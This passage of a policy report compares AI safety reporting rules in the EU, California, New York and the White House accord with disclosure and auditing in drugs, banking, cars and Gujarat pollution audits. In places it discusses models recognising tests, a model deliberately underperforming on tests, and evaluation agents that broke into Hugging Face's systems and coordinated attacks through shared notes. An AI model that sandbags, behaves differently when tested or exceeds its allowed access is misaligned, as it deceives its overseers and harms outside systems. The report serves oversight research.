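German supervisors had another kind of evidence, because they could compare banks' default estimates with the defaults that followed. This comparison takes many loans and some time, but nobody has to understand a bank's model, which may have thousands of parameters. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors would have solved the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would still have adjusted their behaviour to any model that determined their capital requirements.

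In all three cases, researchers checked the firm's reports without having to guess its motives, by comparing them with a record that the firm had less reason or less ability to shape. Turner and colleagues compared articles with FDA files, Behn and colleagues compared banks' estimates with defaults and interest rates, and the engineers in West Virginia compared laboratory results with measurements taken on the road.

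### What carries over to AI

AI models differ from these products in how long they last, how easily outsiders can repeat a test and how soon harm becomes visible.

| Product | How long it stays the same | Can outsiders repeat the test? | When harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Often decades | Only by running another costly trial | Sometimes after years, and a weak benefit may go unnoticed |
| Bank's risk model | Until the bank revises it | Partly, by comparing other banks' estimates | Within about a year, as defaults |
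| Car | Years | Yes, with a car and portable equipment | Drivers don't notice it, but instruments do |
| AI model | Often only months | Yes, with access to the same version | Quickly for common failures, perhaps too late for rare and severe ones |

Any check that takes years is less useful for AI models because developers replace them quickly. The first Turner study appeared two decades after the FDA approved the oldest drug in it, but doctors could still use the findings because they were still prescribing the drugs. A similar study of an AI model would probably appear after the developer had replaced the model. A regulator could still use the study to judge how far to trust that developer's next report, if the developer used similar methods again.

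Road testing carries over best to AI, because AI tests are easy to repeat. An outsider can give a released model tasks that resemble ordinary use and compare the results with the developer's official ones. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, whereas the engineers in West Virginia could test cars that were already on sale. Somebody at Volkswagen had to write software to detect the test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. A difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use would then be a safety problem but not evidence of fraud, and a search for deliberate cheating might find nothing.

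Registration is harder when tests are easy to run. A drug company runs a limited number of trials, each of which takes months to plan. An AI developer may run thousands of tests on many versions of a model, and a register of all of them would be hard to use. A more practical rule would require developers to register in advance the tests they intend to rely on for a release decision, and then report the result of every run, including repeats. As with drugs, such a rule would need enforcing.

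Checking forecasts against outcomes works only for failures that happen often. Suppose a developer says that its safeguards fail on one harmful request in 1,000, and the true figure is one in 100. A regulator that tried 1,000 such requests would expect ten failures instead of one and would soon notice. Now suppose the developer puts the chance of a severe accident at one in 1,000 per model per year, and the truth is again one in 100. If ten such models were in use for five years, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of no accident at all. The regulator would have no way of telling the bad forecast from a good one. (These figures are illustrations.)

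The German evidence suggests a quicker check for such cases. The same banks gave realistic estimates when nothing depended on them and low estimates when their capital depended on them, and their prices revealed the difference. AI developers also describe their models outside their safety reports, for example to customers. If a developer advertised expert-level ability in a field while its safety report put the model well below that field's capability threshold, a regulator would have good reason to ask why before anything went wrong.

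## What AI developers report, and under which rules

A regulator can compare a developer's safety report with its advertising only if the developer has to write one. The European Union and California now require large AI developers to report on the risks of their models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Under all four sets of rules, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval.

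| Rules | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Approval before release | Maximum penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models | The EU's AI Office | No, though the EU can act against a model later | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models | The public and a state emergency office | No | $1 million per violation |
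| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of very large models | The public and a state financial regulator | No, but large developers must register | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House accord | Six companies | A committee of each company's own board | No | None |

### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They expected this part to apply to about 5 to 15 companies but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

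A developer that follows the code gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and when that explanation would stop being true. It must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, describe how the developer ran the tests, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office sees all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

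If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit its full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must send its reasons for going ahead but need not send its test results. People may therefore be using a model before the regulator has seen those results.

The developer decides whether to release the model. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in a framework, a document that describes how it assesses and manages severe risks, and promises to release the model only if it meets those criteria. The AI Office can intervene afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, impose fines and, in serious cases, ask a developer to restrict or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office prefers to start with technical discussions.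 Developers of most models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The fines apply to developers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" as one of the grounds for a fine. The word "incomplete" matters because a firm can mislead a regulator even if everything it says is true, as the theory of disclosure shows.

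### Public reports in California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These developers must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. These summaries can appear in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests and safeguards.

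The state also receives two kinds of report that the public does not see. Developers have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the office, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

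SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers may remove trade secrets and dangerous details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction hid a bad result.

New York's law follows California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and they pay $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The statement covers only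 the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement doesn't screen out unsafe developers.

### Reports to the company's own board

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

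None of the four commitments involves sending a report to the government or publishing one. The accord also creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although President Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't specify a common testing method, so two companies could report good results to their boards from very different tests.

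On 3 December the companies that signed the AI accord agreed to aim for a first board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by that date. Until they settle those standards, outsiders can't tell what a company would have to do to break the accord. Careful and careless developers could both sign it easily, so outsiders learn almost nothing from a signature about how careful a company is.

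### What a false report costs

Penalties can make a claim more believable if they cost a lying developer more than it gains from the lie. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could save $50 million on safeguards by making a false statement about a model. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, so lying would lose money on average if the chance of receiving that fine was above one in 12. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, so the developer would still save at least $49 million even if it was certain to be penalized for one violation.

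This comparison leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the possibility that a prosecutor counts several violations. The European figure is a maximum that the Commission may never impose. Even so, the American fines alone are too small to make a large developer's statements credible. Both states forbid any frontier developer to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but these fines, set in their main penalty clauses, apply only to large developers.

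Both states also penalise large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. This lets developers commit themselves to running a test before release, because the promise now has some legal force. But it also gives them a reason to promise less. A violation is clear if a developer promises five named tests and runs four, but hard to prove if it promised only "appropriate testing". New York's requirement that developers describe their methods "in detail" may help, depending on how strictly the state interprets it.

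A developer can also change its framework, and in both states it has 30 days to publish a major change and the reasons for it. If a developer raised a capability threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed it, the public might learn of the change only after the release.

### Thresholds that developers would rather not reach

Approval thresholds and capability thresholds give developers opposite incentives in testing. A developer seeking approval wants a high safety score, but one facing a capability threshold benefits from scoring below it, because crossing it means adding safeguards, restricting access or delaying release. To detect inflated safety scores, regulators should look for repeated attempts at the test and training on it, and to detect understated capabilities, they should ask whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

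The European code addresses the second problem by requiring developers to describe their elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training they used to draw out a model's abilities. They must also compare the risks from the fully elicited model with the risks once safeguards are in place. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for weak elicitation and for abilities that improve after the assessment.

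This margin can determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose, for example, that a developer's framework requires them for models that can score 80 or more on a test of laboratory skills. A new model scores 72, and the developer thinks better prompts and tools could add anything from 0 to 15 points, with every value equally likely.

1. The model's full ability is somewhere between 72 and 87.
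2. The chance that it is 80 or more is 7/15, or 47 per cent.
3. The developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so it applies the safeguards as a precaution.

Under this rule, the safeguards effectively start at a score of 65 instead of 80. Whether that is too cautious depends on how the burden of the safeguards compares with the harm they prevent. If the burden is 1 and the safeguards prevent an expected harm of 9 from a model above 80, they are worth applying when the chance that the model is above 80 is at least one in nine. That happens at a score of about 67, so "cannot rule out" is close to the best rule here. If the developer knew so little about its tests that the true ability might be 40 points higher than the score, the same rule would cover every model that scored above 40, and the decision would provide little information about any of them.

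A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards could assume a margin of 5 points. It would then estimate the model's ability at 77 at most and conclude that the model was below the threshold. Both conclusions start from the same score of 72, so readers need to know the margin and the evidence for it to judge the decision. A European Model Report has to include details of the margin, but a developer in California can publish a summary without them.

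Readers also have more reason to trust a developer's declaration that its model has crossed a threshold than a declaration that it hasn't. Declaring that a model has crossed the threshold usually loses the developer money, so it has little reason to make that claim falsely unless it hopes to impress customers or investors. Declaring that the model is below the threshold saves money, and a developer with a dangerous model has the most to gain from doing so. However, a precautionary declaration doesn't show that the model is dangerous. In the example, it covers models with any ability from 65 upwards.

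### How developers can manage what others learn

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four ways a company can keep others from learning about risks. It can influence what research people do, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust them, and avoid acknowledging a risk. The table gives an illustration of each practice and the closest requirement in two of the sets of rules.

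| Practice | Illustration | European code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating information | Skipping a test that may go badly | A full risk assessment before a model goes on the market | A framework describing how the developer assesses dangerous abilities |
| Making it visible | Reporting only the best results | All results relevant to the risks | Summaries of the results |
| Shaping its credibility | Choosing a friendly evaluator | Available reports by outside evaluators, and random samples from tests | A summary of how far outside evaluators took part |
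| Acknowledging risk | Calling a known danger speculative | The conditions under which the safety argument would fail | A ban on misleading statements |

The European requirements are stronger in every row, mainly because the AI Office receives evidence as well as conclusions. But a regulator can easily overestimate how much that evidence shows. If a model deliberately does badly in 10 per cent of its attempts at a test, five random samples have only a 41 per cent chance of including at least one such attempt, compared with 96 per cent for 30 samples. The code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, and it should probably do so routinely when a developer reports that a model is just below a threshold. The developer draws the samples itself, so the method works only if it draws them at random.

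Ezell and Bucknall base their categories on what companies in other industries have done. The categories show what a regulator should look for, but not how common these practices are among AI developers. The remedies Ezell and Bucknall propose include outside risk assessments, limits on confidentiality and protection for people who report risks.

California has adopted a version of the last of these. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for telling the authorities, with reasonable cause, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. These employees could reveal that the company left a test out of its report, an omission that no reader of the report could detect. The European code's drafters asked the AI Office to set up a similar reporting channel because they considered the existing legal protections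 too limited.

### How the US government vetted Fable and GPT-5.6

For several weeks in 2026, American developers faced something much closer to approval regulation than any of these rules. The government already had voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In early May, a day after reports that the White House was considering a wider review of new models, it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). On 2 June the president ordered officials to create a voluntary review of the most powerful models before release.

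The following week Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5. Anthropic had kept Mythos from most users because of fears about cyberattacks, as the Associated Press explains in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). On Friday 12 June, the government made Anthropic withdraw both models.

An unnamed source told Axios that officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, citing a national security threat (cited in Demir, 2026, *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*). According to the source, the Commerce Department had sent a letter by 5.30 pm restricting who could use the models and where. The source also said that Anthropic had finished testing Fable with the government before release and had received approval to release it.

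The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic responded by turning the models off for everyone. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It understood that officials had learned of a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

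The government gave national security as its reason but published little else. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who defended the decision by saying that some things mattered more than revenue and a company's valuation before it goes public. Her comment explains the government's priorities but not what it had found. Officials may have had good reason to say so little in public, since describing a working jailbreak would help attackers. That wouldn't stop them from giving Anthropic a full explanation in private, but Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

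Later that month, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to Dean Ball's essay *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional. Ball, a former White House staff member, now has an OpenAI affiliation but says the essay does not represent the company's views. Ball argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission, and that officials would therefore answer every request for a general release with "no" until they had a safety standard. Ball has an interest in the matter, but called the government's security concerns serious and agreed that something had to be done about them.

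In early August the administration presented a voluntary review framework to leading companies, and those present agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The government did not plan to publish the framework. It reportedly covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used to decide may be classified.

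Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president on 9 September to publish the White House's AI framework. There is a case for keeping test questions secret, but hiding the definition of a covered model only leaves developers unsure whether the review applies to them.

The White House seemed to have changed direction by the end of September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order, which set up government scrutiny before release, with the accord, which relies on companies to police themselves.

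### What a refusal reveals

A refusal should lower the public's belief that a model is safe only if the government refuses unsafe models more often than safe ones. Suppose that belief starts at 0.6, as in the running example. If the government refuses 90 per cent of unsafe models and 20 per cent of safe ones, a refusal lowers it to 0.25. If Ball is right and the government refuses every powerful model, safe and unsafe models are equally likely to be refused, and the belief stays at 0.6.

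People who can't tell which policy the government follows should end up with a belief in between. If they consider the two policies equally likely, they should expect the government to refuse 60 per cent of safe models and 95 per cent of unsafe ones, so their belief that a model is safe should fall to about 0.49 after a refusal. An unexplained refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the officials were careful and well informed.

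Anthropic's complaint about the standard amounts to the same argument. If almost every model has some narrow jailbreak, finding one in Fable doesn't distinguish it from safer models. The company had an interest in saying so, and outsiders couldn't check the claim because they hadn't seen the evidence. A jailbreak that gave real help with serious attacks and failed on comparable models would have been a much better reason for withdrawal.

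The political background makes the decision still harder to interpret. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had already filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. Public information does not show whether the dispute influenced the June order, but an observer who thought it might have would have to treat the order as weaker evidence about Fable.

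If the Axios source is right, the government also reversed its own approval within days. The reversal could be sensible, because hundreds of millions of users may find a flaw that a small team of testers missed. But it makes an approval less valuable to developers. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, firms that can't rely on a standard give up sooner on products that would have turned out to be safe.

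A developer knows more about its own model than the public does, so when a regulator refuses approval, the developer mainly needs to know what to fix. It can act on "your safeguards failed against this method" but not on "national security." Waiting also costs developers money because, as Ball points out, they earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that takes six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of the lead. Developers of safe and unsafe models both lose this time, so a delay of the same length for everyone does little to discourage unsafe models in particular.

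The voluntary review may also affect models that never go through it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Some of Nolan's sources feared that customers would switch to closed models with the government's blessing. If a model lacks that blessing, customers can't tell whether it failed the review, its developer chose not to submit it, or it was never eligible. This is the problem Dye's model describes. A public list of the kinds of model that are eligible would solve part of it.

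### Models that regulators may not know about

Developers often use a model inside the company before they release it, and they may never release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that such models can pose different risks because companies often use versions that comply with any request, and may let them read private code, run programs on company servers or start training other models. When a product is on sale, users, journalists and competitors may notice a fault and report it. They can't do this for an internal model, so a regulator depends almost entirely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

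In 2026, outsiders learned about an unreleased model by accident, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan summarises a report of an August talk in which two OpenAI researchers traced the breach back to early May. Agents evaluating the unreleased model had trouble completing security tasks and began leaving notes for each other in an internal software store. They later used these notes to share partial attacks and divide up work. A reporting rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would not have covered this model at the time.

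The existing rules go somewhat further. California and New York require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, and to send the confidential summaries described earlier. But developers only have to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally, and neither law defines that word. The summaries also don't have to include the underlying test data.

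Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU's AI Act probably covers many models that companies use only internally. But a developer has to send the AI Office a detailed Model Report only when it puts a model on the market. Before then, the office relies mainly on the developer's framework, which describes its methods in general terms.

Incident reports can fill part of this gap, but the rules define incidents differently. A developer that follows the European code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's systems during a test without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident would probably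 not meet California's definition.

New York's register will list large developers but not their models. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because regulators need information to oversee internal models but can get it only through oversight. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

This uncertainty weakens the unravelling argument, which works only if the regulator knows that a firm has something to disclose. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all large developers have an unreleased model that is much stronger than their public ones, and that 60 per cent of those mention it in their summaries. Then 29 per cent of the developers that mention no such model have one. The regulator can't treat all these developers as if they were hiding something, since most are not, and it can't tell which ones to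 investigate.

A regulator could reduce the problem by asking each developer to list every model above a certain size, including those it uses only internally, or to state that it has none. In California or New York, a developer that wanted to keep a model hidden would then have to make a false statement instead of staying silent, and one employee or leaked document could expose the lie. New York's office can add reporting requirements, so it may be able to ask for such a list without a new law. The fines would still be small, but the state would know which models to ask about.

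## What outside auditors add to a developer's claim

A rule against false reports deters a developer only if it expects someone to find out. Suppose a false report gains the developer G. With probability q somebody detects it, and the developer then loses the gain and pays a further cost F. Lying earns (1 − q) × G − q × F on average, so honesty pays when

q ≥ G / (G + F).

If G is 100, the chance of detection has to be at least 91 per cent when F is 10, but only 50 per cent when F is 100.

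The invented AI developer from earlier has a turnover of $20 billion and could save $50 million on safeguards by making a false statement. The table compares the penalties in California and the European Union with those in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill before the US Congress that would allow up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

| Rules | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed |
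|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 98% |
| FRONTIER Act, if the violation lasts 200 days | $200 million | 20% |
| European Union | $600 million | 8% |

These figures assume that the authorities impose the maximum fine and that the developer also loses the $50 million. If it keeps the money, q must be at least G/F, which is impossible when the fine is smaller than the gain. The bill would let the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, but that would only stop the developer from saving more.

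An outside auditor can raise q, but only if it reports what it finds. If an auditor detects 90 per cent of false reports but keeps quiet about half of those it detects to please its client, q is only 45 per cent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor. The auditor measures the plant's emissions in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certificate every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and analysis at a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

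Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to the new system for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least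 accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors.

| Share of readings | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Dust just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
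| Dust just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The back-checks found 59 per cent of dust readings at the old-system plants above the limit, while the plants' own auditors reported 7 per cent. If the plants had produced the cluster just below the limit honestly, by cleaning up only as much as the law required, the back-checks would have shown it too.

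The table also gives a rough estimate of the auditors' false-pass rate, the share of bad cases that they pass. If auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit, those hired by the plants passed about 65 per cent of the readings that were over it (29 points out of 44), while assigned auditors passed about 14 per cent.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors moving to the new system.

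About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had the plants' emissions measured again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. These plants cut their emissions because they were the most likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where emissions were up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where they were over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour where F was large.

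The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But readings reported by assigned auditors jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer. Under both the old and new systems, about three in ten plants filed no audit each year, and there are signs that under the old system these included very dirty plants.

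### Adding an audit to a self-report

In the running example, the regulator starts with a belief of 0.6 that the product is safe and approves it if that belief reaches 0.9. Suppose that 95 per cent of safe developers and 60 per cent of unsafe ones would report favourably on themselves. An auditor then passes 90 per cent of safe products and 15 per cent of unsafe ones, whatever the developer reported. All these rates are invented, though the 15 per cent is close to the estimate for Gujarat's assigned auditors.

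1. The prior odds are 1.5.
2. The self-report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60 = 1.58. It raises the odds to 2.38 and the belief to 0.70, so the regulator still refuses.
3. A pass from the auditor has a ratio of 0.90/0.15 = 6. It raises the odds to 14.25 and the belief to 0.93, so the regulator approves.

If the auditor passed 65 per cent of unsafe products, as the auditors hired by Gujarat's plants did, the regulator's belief that the product is safe would rise to only 0.77, and the audit would not change the decision.

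The calculation also assumes that the auditor runs new tests. If the audit mostly repeats the developer's own tests, an unsafe product that did well the first time will probably do well again. Suppose 60 per cent of the unsafe products with a favourable self-report would also pass such an audit. A pass would then raise the regulator's belief that the product is safe to only 0.78, even if the auditor is honest.

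Now suppose the developer can choose among ten auditors. Nine are strict, with the pass rates above. The tenth is lenient and passes 98 per cent of safe products and 65 per cent of unsafe ones. Developers know which auditor is lenient, but the regulator doesn't. In the table, the regulator knows how developers get their auditors and draws the right conclusion from a pass.

| How the developer gets its auditor | Unsafe products that pass | Belief after a favourable self-report and a pass | Regulator's average payoff per developer |
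|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns a strict auditor | 15% | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| The regulator draws one of the ten at random | 20% | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| The developer chooses the lenient auditor | 65% | 0.78 | 0 |
| The developer tries three strict auditors and shows one pass | 39% | 0.86 | 0 |

When auditors are assigned at random, the lenient auditor halves the value of the system. When developers can choose, even safe ones prefer the lenient auditor because it is slightly more likely to pass them, and the regulator then has to refuse everyone. If the regulator wrongly believed that every auditor was strict, it would approve these products and lose 0.85 per developer on average. Secretly trying several auditors makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, just as rerunning a test does.

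Letting developers choose their auditor does little harm if the regulator can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, because it can then ignore the lenient one's reports. Safe developers would go to a strict auditor, since only its pass would bring approval. Back-checks give a regulator this information. Duflo and colleagues also mention some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so the market may have rewarded honesty to some extent.

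Leniency also raises the penalty needed for deterrence. If an unsafe developer gains 100 by lying, a strict auditor that catches the lie 85 per cent of the time deters the developer when the penalty, F, is at least 18. With the lenient auditor, F has to be at least 186.

### Who will audit AI developers

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, CNA reports. By the same date they are to announce how they will check that their models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard, so each company can choose its own. Letting companies choose their auditors was also a weakness of Gujarat's old system, but the regulator there received the auditor's report, which the accord doesn't require.

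No law required outside evaluations of AI models when the companies signed the accord, according to NPR. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose the role of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complains that such laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Its author works at Fathom, which promotes licensed verification organisations as the remedy, and says that bills, studies and pilot schemes based on the idea are under way in several states, including California.

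The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would create two kinds of outside review. One is a yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. It would apply to developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

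Such an audit can find that a developer kept every promise in its framework even if the framework is weak. For the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, the bill therefore adds a review of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would carry out the review and report at least every six months, covering models in internal use as well as released ones. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. It would also have to describe any important limits on the organisation's access.

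The bill includes some of the measures that worked in Gujarat. The government could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like a back-check, although the bill does not require a fixed share of random checks. The government could not assign verifiers to developers. Even when a developer cannot tie this year's fee to a good result, it can hire a different verifier next year, so a verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient.

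A lenient verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Lawsuits would be a much smaller threat, because the bill protects verifiers from them except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lenient report wins a verifier a contract worth $5 million, while losing the licence would cost it another $50 million in future business. By the deterrence condition, the verifier earns more by being honest if the chance of exposure is at least 9 per cent. Exposure may be that likely for safeguards that fail often, but perhaps not for a flaw that causes one severe accident in many years.

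The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version on 19 November but had not yet released the full text. Under the new version, more protective state laws would survive, so California could still adopt a stricter audit rule.

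### What evaluators can do now

For now, evaluators work on whatever terms they can negotiate with a developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, NPR reports. It reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

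An evaluator with less time tries fewer prompts and tools, so it is more likely to miss an ability that would put the model over a capability threshold.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff apart from free use of their products. Developers give it access to unreleased models and free computing power. METR says these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, though it decides its own research methods. Hatheway adds that outsiders who have no relationship with a developer often can't get full access to its models. An evaluator that takes no fee can therefore still lose model access or free computing power by annoying a developer.

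In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. This could solve the problem of outside evaluators visiting only briefly. But Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so it has more to lose from a critical report.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Access | Publication |
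|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company chooses; the accord doesn't settle payment | Not specified | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer does both, but pay can't depend on the result | All information reasonably needed, including unredacted documents | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer hires a licensed organisation | The same, for ongoing monitoring as well | A summary and a redacted report |
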